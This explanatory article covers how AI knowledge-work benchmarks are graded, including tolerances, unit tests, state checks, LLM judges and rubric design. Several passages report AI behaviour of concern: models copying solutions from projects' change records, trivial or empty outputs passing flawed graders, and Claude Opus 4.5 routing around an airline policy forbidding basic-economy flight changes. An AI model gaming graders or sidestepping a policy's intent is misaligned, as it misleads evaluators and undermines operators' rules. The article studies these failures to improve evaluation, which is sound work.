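# Grading knowledge-work benchmarks: deterministic checks, rubrics and open-ended model outputs

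## What it means to grade knowledge work

A knowledge-work benchmark is a set of professional tasks and a method for scoring an AI system's work on them. Knowledge work uses knowledge to produce more knowledge, as when a lawyer reads contracts and writes advice, or an analyst reads accounts and builds a forecast. Each benchmark task is one piece of such work and consists of an instruction, usually some files, and a rule for scoring the response. The work product is what the system leaves for someone to use, which may be a document, a spreadsheet or a changed record in a database. The grader is whatever turns that work product into a score.

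Benchmark makers long avoided most of the difficulty of grading by asking for a label or a multiple-choice answer, which a program can mark. This takes little effort and is exact, but it can measure a different skill. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites an experiment in which law students with access to GPT-4 gained 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but none on essays. Testing whether a system can write an essay or a memo therefore requires grading one it has written.

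### An invented example: the contract memo

Suppose a company that makes laboratory pumps has found a buyer, and its lawyer needs to know which contracts require the other party's consent before the owners sell. The task is to write the lawyer a memo that identifies those contracts and advises what to do about them. The task materials include twelve contracts as text files and the information that the buyer will purchase all of the company's shares. The company, its contracts and every memo about them are invented.

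The warehouse lease, the bank loan and a software licence need it because each has a clause that applies when control of the company changes hands. Four of the other nine contracts forbid the company to transfer them to anyone else, but those clauses do not apply here because the company remains the party to its contracts in a share sale.

Lawyers do this kind of reading in every acquisition. The law firm Weil, in *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by “Operation of Law”*, treats it as fundamental to checking a company before a purchase. Weil points out that the answer depends on the wording of the clause and on whether the deal is a purchase of assets, a purchase of shares or a merger. The task therefore has to state the form of the deal, because otherwise there would be no single correct list and a careful memo would have to give several.

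Code can check the three names. If the memo must end with a list of the contracts by file name, a short program can compare that list with the reference answer, the solution the benchmark's author considers correct. Twelve contracts allow 4,096 different lists, including the empty one, and the program accepts only one, so a blind guess will almost never pass.

The advice is harder to check with a program. The lawyer needs it to be sound, complete and easy to use. If the bank can demand its money back on the day of the sale, for instance, the memo should tell her to get the bank's agreement first. It should name the software licence and give its deadline, and it should let her find the relevant clauses without rereading twelve contracts. A program could search the memo for the word "deadline", but a memo can contain the word and get the date wrong. Two good memos can also give different advice.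 One might recommend writing to all three parties at once, while another might recommend waiting to write to the landlord until the bank has agreed, to keep news of the sale from spreading.

### What a score supports

A system that gets the list right on this task and on forty others like it has shown that it can find consent clauses in contracts it is given. Its score doesn't support any claim about legal advice, because no advice was graded.

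*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of reporting benchmarks that makes this visible. The benchmark maker first names the work activity that the task represents, then describes the test setting, then specifies the work product that the activity must yield. The maker then decides which parts of the product to inspect and records that decision in a fourth entry. For the contract memo, the activity is analysis plus advising, two of the 18 activities that Hua and colleagues derived from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The setting is twelve text files, a stated form of deal and no client to question. The required product is the whole memo, but if the program is the only grader, the evaluated result is a list of three names.

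Only some unchecked requirements are defects in the benchmark. Hua and colleagues record an "evaluation gap" when the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims call for a property that the grader never inspects. They record a "scope boundary" when the requirement comes only from normal office practice, in which case the score still supports what the benchmark's makers claimed. In the contract memo example, ungraded advice is a gap because the instruction asked for advice, while an unchecked requirement for a senior partner's signature would be a boundary.

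Hua and colleagues give an example from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering work. The task is to write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. The tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad scripts: one uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding a single check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file was enough to reject all three scripts while still passing the reference solution. Passing the original tests is therefore evidence that a correctly formatted file arrived, but not that it contained the right records.

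The same exercise gives different answers for other benchmarks. In OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the grade depends on one final number, while in GDPval experts compare whole deliverables with a professional's. Filling in the entries takes judgment too. When a second author coded the three benchmark cases without seeing the first coding, the two agreed fully on 7 of 12 entries and partly on the other 5.

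### Code, models and people

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that departs from the expected pattern. A model grader, or LLM judge, can read free text and decide whether it meets a criterion or which of two texts is better. It costs more than code, and developers have to calibrate it against human graders. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

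The grading method tends to depend on the work product. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys 79 benchmarks of digital work and lists how each is graded. In law, the two older benchmarks, LegalBench and LawBench, mostly collect labels and short answers, which programs score. Harvey LAB collects legal documents, which an LLM judge scores against written criteria. Experts do the grading in only two of the 79 benchmarks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Many benchmarks use code to grade the parts that have one right answer and a judge to grade the prose.

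A deterministic grader is code that applies a fixed check, so the same output always gets the same score. An AI system's score can still vary between attempts, because it may write a different contract memo each time. A deterministic grader can also be wrong. For example, a program that passes every memo longer than two pages is deterministic, but it would pass a long memo that misreads the contract.

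Written criteria do not guarantee consistent grades when a model or a person applies them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' stored answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts under fixed instructions, then repeated the run without changing anything. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was zero throughout. The outcome (a win for either side, or a tie) changed between runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about a point because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

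Other judges are much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM judge read 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a job incomplete, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, omitted it or claimed to have finished. Given identical input eight times, the judge returned the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. The two results are compatible if judges are inconsistent mainly on close calls. Yorke found that a rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where the judge had rated the two answers equal, and about 5% where it had strongly preferred one. In the overclaiming study, the judge's verdict varied in 69 cases, and in 43 of those it varied between "claimed to have finished" and "omitted".

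Physicians show a similar pattern. HealthBench tests AI answers to medical questions, and physicians judged whether each answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 such cases, most of them judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5%. Very little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The method partly produces this result, because the same votes were used to measure an answer's quality, but a weaker effect remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own votes from the measure.

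### Reliability and validity

A grading method is reliable if it gives nearly the same score whoever does the grading and whenever they do it. It is valid if the score tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. A method can have either property without the other. Suppose two clerks and two law partners grade contract memos on the quality of their advice. The clerks award points for length, so their scores may agree closely without measuring that quality. The partners judge the advice itself but may still disagree on the scores.

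| Memo | Clerk 1 | Clerk 2 | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partners' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound advice | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B, middling | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| C, poor and very long | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The clerks agree perfectly but rank the memos backwards. The partners differ by up to three points, and one of them prefers B to A, but their average puts the memos in the right order. This validity belongs to the average, so a lawyer who gets a grade from one partner on one memo can't rely much on that grade.

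Averaging the grades of several graders greatly reduces the effect of their disagreement. Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 professors at US law schools all marked one set of essays and had no guide to scoring them. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the mean of all 17 reached .96. These figures fit the standard formula for averaging, in which the mean of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) if one grader has reliability r. For r = .58 and k = 17, this gives .96. Averaging cannot remove an error that the graders share. Other studies that Nagl cites found that grades on law exams rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If all 17 professors favored long essays, those essays would still get higher mean grades, even though the mean is highly reliable.

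Few benchmarks can have 17 experts grade each answer, and lawyers on smaller panels differ widely in their grades. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, describes an earlier study of 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Those graders had a model solution but no point scheme. For BenGER itself, three reviewers graded each of 45 answers blind against a shared rubric (a written list of criteria), and a single reviewer's reliability was .63. That is not much higher than the .58 for the professors who had no guide, although the exams and the graders differ too much for a strict comparison.

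LLM judges can fail the way the clerks did. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly steady but useless. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others, according to human annotators, made the claim broader or more certain, so the verdict should have changed. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the others.

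So high agreement is a weak reason to trust a grader, and pursuing it can narrow what a benchmark tests. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, which is sensible advice against vague instructions. Checking the three names in the contract memo easily meets that standard, but judging whether to approach the landlord early may not. A benchmark maker who applies the standard strictly will drop the landlord question, so the graders will agree more often, but the benchmark will cover less of the lawyer's job.

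### False fails and false passes

A false fail is good work that the grader marks as bad, and a false pass is bad work that the grader marks as good. The program that checks the three names can make both errors. It would fail a memo that gives excellent advice but lists the warehouse's street address instead of the lease's file name. It would pass a memo that lists the names as instructed but tells the lawyer to contact the bank after the sale, when the bank can already demand repayment. That result is correct for the names, and is a false pass only if someone treats it as a grade for the whole memo.

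Judges given expert criteria can also make the error. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an LLM judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a professional exam, and it gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given the same three judgments 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors.

A benchmark's headline score can hide many such mistakes. Suppose a grader marks 100 contract memos, of which 60 are good, and it fails 12 of the good ones and passes 10 of the bad ones. The reported pass rate is 58%, close to the true 60%, although 22 verdicts are wrong. The errors may not cancel if they fall unevenly across systems. If one system writes its good memos in the form the benchmark's author expected, and a rival writes equally good ones in another form, the false fails lower only the rival's score.

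## Deterministic graders: what they reject and what they let through

A deterministic check compares one feature of the work product with something the benchmark's author specified in advance. Each kind of check relies on an assumption about correct work. It produces a false fail when good work breaks that assumption and a false pass when bad work happens to satisfy it.

### Matching text and numbers

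Exact match accepts an output only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually after a program has removed differences in spacing and punctuation. This works reliably only when a correct answer has one written form. If the reference answer is "543 million" and the program can't convert units, an output of "543,000,000" will fail. Exact match also accepts lucky guesses. If the reference answer is "yes" to the question of whether a warehouse lease requires the landlord's consent, a system that answers "yes" to every such question will pass without reading the lease.

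Some graders also assume the answer will appear in a particular place, such as after "Answer:". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and found flaws in how success was measured in seven of them.

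Graders often loosen exact match by accepting any output that contains the reference answer. This accepts a correct answer written as a full sentence, but it also lets through more bad work. If the reference is "required", the check will pass "consent is not required". An agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader searched the reply for text copied from the company's database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass.

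The grader can allow a tolerance for numerical answers. A common measure is the absolute relative error, |ŷ − y| / |y| × 100, where y is the reference answer and ŷ is the system's. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), which introduced the software company Databricks' benchmark of Treasury questions, gives the example of a true value of 543 million and an answer of 543.1 million. The error is about 0.02%, so the answer fails at a tolerance of zero and passes at 0.1%.

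A tolerance allows for harmless rounding differences, but it can also pass answers reached by the wrong method. On one question about the federal debt ratio, models took figures from a different government source, applied the wrong definition of debt and still landed within about 0.5% of the reference answer. A tolerance of 1% would have passed them. In the same paper, models that answered without any documents got under 3% of the questions right at zero tolerance and between 17% and 24% at a tolerance of 5%, because many of their estimates were close. Setting the tolerance at zero excludes those estimates, but it also fails an analyst who did everything correctly and rounded at an earlier step. No tolerance can reliably accept rounding differences and reject wrong methods, because a rounding difference and a wrong definition can produce errors of the same size.

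### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench shows how a sensible tolerance can go wrong. Each task gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent must set up the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Many scientific programs use random numbers, so two correct runs can give slightly different figures. The benchmark therefore uses three manual runs of each task to set a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time, and accepts any answer inside it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, describes the rule.

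The standard formula for such an interval is x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n), where x̄ is the mean of n runs, s is their standard deviation (a measure of their spread) and t is a value that depends on n. For three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval is x̄ ± 4.97s. The first two rows below are invented.

| Results of three runs | Standard deviation | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 96.0, 96.2, 96.4 | 0.2 | 95.2 to 97.2 |
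| 90, 95, 100 | 5 | 70.2 to 119.8 |
| 96.124991 each time | 0 | 96.124991 only |

The last row caused the trouble. If a program uses no random numbers, all three runs agree, so s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Anthropic reports that the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", although 96.12 is that value correctly rounded to two decimal places. The makers had meant the interval to cover rounding as well as random variation, but three runs that print every decimal place contain no information about how an agent might round. The rule was therefore strictest for the most reproducible results. It is also too lenient when results are noisy. If the figures in the table's second row are percentages, the grader would accept any accuracy from 71% to 100%.

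Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%, but most of that rise came from changing the scaffold rather than the grading. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools and passing the results back to it. The 42% came from CORE-Agent, the benchmark makers' own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and told the makers that it did far better. They confirmed a score of 78% with the original grading.

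| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

The makers then corrected the grading, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. They read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks, all of which the grader had marked wrong, and judged all eight correct. Some had been marked wrong because of the zero-width interval. Others were based on a valid reading of an ambiguous question, but the grader accepted only a different reading. The makers also removed a ninth task because it required a dataset that was no longer online. The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the 53-point gain, and the grading fixes account for 17.

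That division depends on the order of the changes. The makers did not report a regraded score for the original CORE-Agent run, and the fixes might have added less to that run, because an agent that can't get the code to run never gets to submit "96.12". The scaffold effect is also unusually large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

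The makers say they missed these grading errors earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when they built the benchmark. As agents improve, genuine failures become rarer and grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures, so reading those failures is a good way to find false fails. It cannot find false passes, and the post describes no similar review of the answers that passed, so the 95% score is corrected only for false fails. The makers now treat this version of CORE-Bench as solved and planned to move on to a set of papers they had held back.

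### Unit tests and the SWE-Bench audits

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the output. Grading with such tests assumes that they check all the behavior that matters and nothing else.

Zhu and colleagues give a simple example of tests that cover too few kinds of input. The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, had a similar fault. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this fault overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

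Benchmarks that borrow tests from real projects often have the opposite fault and reject correct work. SWE-Bench Pro takes past changes to software projects and asks a system to write each change again. The system passes if its code satisfies the tests for the new feature without breaking anything else. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%. Some of the tests behind that figure require the exact names that the original developers gave to parts of their code, so a system fails if it writes working code under another name.

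OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a larger 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

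The auditors sorted the faults into four kinds:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details of the code that the instructions never mention
- underspecified instructions, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass
- misleading instructions, which contradict the tests or point to the wrong behavior.

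OpenAI says the strict tests arose because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change they had in front of them, and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it. The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. False passes may be harder to spot, since nothing visibly goes wrong.

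The published scores show that models can also gain points on broken tasks. In eight months the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came on broken tasks. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. For the others, a model must have met requirements that were missing from its instructions or contradicted them. It could do this by guessing the developers' habits or by having seen the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

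When a grader both rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, subtracting a fixed amount won't correct the score. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, recommended its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and tests that were too strict in 35.5%. These problems were selected because o3 struggled with them, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full 500, plus any the audit missed among the problems that o3 solved.

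### Checking the final state

Other graders check the state the system leaves behind, such as a database record, a file or a changed setting, rather than its written response. These state checks are reliable only if their author has described every acceptable end state and only correct work can reach one.

Such a check produces false fails in OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks. Many of its grading scripts look for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering a leading open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. A check can also fail an agent that reaches a better end state than the author's, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

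The best-known false pass comes from the original τ-bench. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses, so the grader checks that the database has not changed. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns an empty response to everything, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent that read the rules and talked to the customers passed 35% of the airline tasks.

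A refusal and a failure to respond leave the database in the same state, so the check scores them the same. This makes the GPT-4o agent's score very hard to interpret. An agent could reach 35% by handling more than half of the permitted requests and granting all the forbidden ones, or by handling none of the permitted requests and leaving the database unchanged for most of the forbidden ones. Separate scores for the two kinds of request would distinguish these agents, and a check of the reply would identify an agent that never responded. Running a do-nothing agent before release takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem.

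The same trick can work on LLM judges. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

A state check can also inspect too small a part of the state. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws, and one of its attacks makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader searched the database's log for the word "SLEEP" without checking that the command had run. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. Zhu and colleagues found that this grading error overstated performance by 32.5%, and they corrected the check.

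In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest member of the τ-bench family, a coding agent has to build a complete customer-service agent, which then serves simulated customers that the coding agent never saw. The coding agent's score depends on how well those conversations go, so mistakes in grading them would distort its score.

### Checking the steps

A grader can check which tools an agent used, and in what order, instead of checking the result. This assumes that whoever writes the test knows every good way to reach the result. Anthropic's guide to evaluation includes an example test for fixing a login bug, and one of its checks requires the agent to read a file in a certain folder, call the editing tool and run the tests. An agent that fixed the bug by running a command instead of calling the editing tool would fail that check, but an agent that read the file,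 edited the wrong line, ran the tests and ignored the errors would pass.

Anthropic found that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't foresee. It advises grading what the agent produced instead. This is a sound default, but sometimes the task requires a particular step. Another of Anthropic's example tests, about a customer who wants a refund, requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. A refund paid without verification could leave the same payment record as a proper one, so checking only the refund would miss the error.

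### Requirements that the instruction leaves out

Any of these checks can fail good work by enforcing a requirement the instruction never mentioned. Anthropic describes an example from Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include building an operating system kernel from source and training a machine-learning model. An audit found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so an agent that saved a correct script elsewhere would fail.

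METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, made a subtler mistake in the tasks it uses to measure the length of jobs AI agents can complete. In several tasks, it told the agent to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only results that exceeded that score. Models that stopped at the target as instructed failed, so the error both lowered scores and favored models that paid less attention to their instructions. This account comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those that lost points.

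Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes. This catches impossible tasks and graders that don't work at all, but it can easily miss a file path that the instruction doesn't state, because the author knows where the script should go and will save the reference solution there. Someone who has seen only the instruction is more likely to reveal that the path is missing.

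### Narrowing the task until code can mark it

When code can grade only part of a job, benchmark makers often reduce the job to one checkable answer. OfficeQA Pro is a careful example. Databricks wanted to test analysis of large collections of company documents, and used 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins as a stand-in. It also wanted to avoid expert grading, which it considers a burden in GDPval, so it wrote 133 questions that each have a single answer, almost always a number, and set the tolerance at zero.

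One question concerns income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. A manager might ask an analyst how receipts had grown over those years, but the benchmark question requires the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted to the figures by ordinary least squares. It specifies that receipts are net of refunds and in billions of nominal dollars, that the calculation uses the year unaltered, and that both results should be rounded to the nearest thousandth and placed in square brackets. Each detail removes a choice on which two competent analysts might differ. The rounding instruction also prevents the kind of error that occurred in CORE-Bench, because it specifies the number of decimal places.

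Databricks then looked for questions whose wording allowed more than one correct answer. A second person answered each question from the same pages, and a third reviewed any disagreement. Next, Databricks ran AI agents on the questions and had reviewers study the conflicting answers. The reviewers left a question unchanged if the agent had made a mistake, rewrote it if the wording made the agent's answer equally correct, and corrected the reference answer if only the agent's answer was right.

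The resulting grader is cheap to run, gives the same verdict every time and is very hard to satisfy by guessing. It also makes progress easy to follow. In March 2026 the leading agents averaged 34.1%. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported 50% for GPT-5.5 in May, and Parsewise, a company that sells document analysis, later listed Claude Fable 5 at 57.9%. The rise can't be due to more lenient judging, since the checks are deterministic.

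Later in 2026, Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* announced a successor with 90 questions on about 120,000 pages of federal accounts and the same zero tolerance. Five models running in their developers' own scaffolds averaged 26.0%, and the winning team in a competition between universities reached 63.3%.

Hua and colleagues point out that the original benchmark does not score a memo, a table of evidence, citations or a record of the formulas. These are the analyst's actual product, and a manager would need some of them to check the number or defend it to someone else. Exact match also gives full marks for a right number reached by a faulty method. It gives no partial credit, so a system that makes a single slip at the end scores zero.

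The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system can choose a suitable method. One question in the new version asks for a forecast of five agencies' combined spending in 1989. It names the forecasting method, describes the two series to build, fixes the starting value for one of them and gives the permitted range of a parameter. Many forecasts would be defensible without these details, but supplying them means the question tests only whether a system can find the figures and carry out a given procedure. Databricks kept only questions whose interpretation and answer its reviewers found unambiguous, which excluded questions on which good analysts would reasonably disagree.

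Even this much care does not always leave one right answer. The Treasury often revises its figures, so a question about a past year may have both an original answer and a revised one. Parsewise says that later bulletins had superseded the reference answers to 15 of the 133 questions in OfficeQA Pro. Bozhinov, in *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, reports that regrading those questions raises Parsewise's own score from 58.65% to 69.92%, a gain of 15 questions. Parsewise benefits from that conclusion, so the size of the correction needs an independent check, but the ambiguity is real. Databricks explains that a question in the new version about the growth of Medicare spending requires the latest revised figures, but the question asks only for the "reported" figures. Unless a general instruction tells the agent to use revised figures, an agent that uses the figures as first published will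 fail for the same reason as one that saved its script in the wrong folder.

A low score on a narrowed task is more informative than a high one. A memo built on a wrong number is a bad memo however well it reads, so a system that often gets the numbers wrong can't yet be trusted to write one alone. But getting every number right doesn't show that a system can decide which numbers the memo needs.

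The contract memo task has the same limit. Its author could make more of the advice checkable by asking for the date on which the bank can demand its money back. Code could mark the answer, and a wrong date would be a serious fault. But the question would also reveal that the bank can demand repayment, which the lawyer was relying on the system to point out.

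## Outputs the benchmark's author did not expect

An unanticipated output is one of a kind that the grader's author did not have in mind when writing the grader. It can be good or bad. The empty replies that passed τ-bench's refund tasks were unanticipated, and so is a memo that solves the lawyer's problem by a route the author never considered. The contract memo could surprise its author in at least five ways:

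- A different valid method: the memo advises the company to repay the bank loan on the day of the sale, so it leaves the bank off the list of consents.
- A result better than the reference answer: the memo lists a fourth contract, whose consent clause is in an amendment that the author overlooked.
- Compliance with the letter of a rule but not its intent: the instruction sets a limit of two pages, and the system meets it by using six-point type.
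- Useful work nobody asked for: the memo points out that a supply contract expires a week before the sale.
- A justified refusal or question: the lease refers to a schedule that is missing from the files, and the system asks for it before giving a list.

The program that checks for three names would fail the memo without the bank, the memo with the fourth contract and the request for the missing schedule. It would pass the memo in tiny type and give no extra credit for the warning about the supply contract.

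Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Eight of the 28 had allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. In some cases that approach was the benchmark's own solution, and in others a leading model had found it.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which an agent scored 0 because its correct answer differed from the reference answer. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched the reply for "1628". Benchmarks in the τ-bench family multiply a 0-or-1 score for the final database by a 0-or-1 score for the facts the agent must tell the customer. The database was right, so the task scored 1 × 0 = 0, although expert reviewers passed it.

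Reviewers need to separate correct but unexpected outputs from real mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (correct answers that the grader fails to recognize) and benchmark errors (such as wrong reference solutions), and counts only model errors against the model.

An agent can fail a task by asking a reasonable question that the benchmark has no fixed answer to. *SABER* (2025), an audit of τ-bench by Amazon researchers, found retail tasks in which the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. A careful agent asks which one. The simulated customer has no instructions about this and may name any of the cards, but the grader accepts only one.

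Refusals can also distort a measure of ability. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model refused roughly 30% of tasks. A score of zero on those tasks doesn't show whether the model could have done them, or whether it was right to refuse.

### The condo seller's deadline

A rubric can reward unrequested work only if its author thought of that work first. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) includes a tax benchmark, released in October 2026, that tries to reward such work. Tax experts wrote 50 assignments with 1,789 supporting files, and the criteria include important issues that the client doesn't raise.

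In one assignment, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US tax law lets her exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. For a January 2027 sale, the five years begin in January 2022. If she lived there from then until August 2024, she has 31 months and needs only 24, so either date works.

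An agent that explains this has answered her question. But each month of delay takes a month of residence out of the five-year window. If the sale happened after August 2027, she would have too little residence left in the window and could lose the exclusion. Surge AI ran the task five times per model, and Claude Opus mentioned the deadline in all five runs while Astra mentioned it in none.

Surge AI passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. On a rubric with fewer than 20 criteria, an attempt must meet all of them, so otherwise correct advice can fail because of one omission. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. The threshold is strict but fair given the benchmark's stated purpose of testing an adviser's judgment as well as the answers to a client's questions.

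Anna didn't ask about the deadline, but the rubric's author had thought of it. If she had rented out the condo after leaving, an agent might also have warned her that the exclusion doesn't cover gain from depreciation during the rental. That warning would get no credit if the rubric's author had not thought of it. Experienced authors can anticipate more of these useful additions, but responses still get no credit for any they miss.

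A state check can be stricter about unexpected outputs. τ-bench requires the final database to match the stored one exactly, so an agent that corrected a second mistake in the customer's record unasked would fail.

### The basic economy ticket

The best-documented dispute over letter and intent comes from τ²-bench's airline tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, published the policy that agents had to follow in the original version. These rules matter here:

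- Customers cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can change the flights on other tickets.
- All customers, including those on basic economy, can change cabin if they keep the same flights and pay the difference.
- All customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, business customers can still cancel, but the others need insurance and a qualifying reason, unless the airline cancelled the flight.
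- The agent must deny requests that the policy forbids.

In τ²-bench, the correct response to a customer who asks to change basic economy flights is to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model found two ways around this restriction without being told to look for any. One was to cancel the reservation and book a new one for the desired dates. The other was to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, change the flights under that cabin's rules, and in some cases downgrade the ticket afterwards. In its reasoning, the model used the word "heartbreaking" to describe the situation of one customer, who had a death in the family.

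The grader marked these attempts as failures. Anthropic then made its own version of the airline tasks that dealt with the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and grading.

| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Anthropic does not report how many of the 17.7 points came from the loopholes alone, but the corrections change how the models compare. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are level on the original tasks and 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 goes from 7 points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead.

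When Anthropic also tried a clearer policy, which stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. The original failures therefore depended partly on the rule's wording. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

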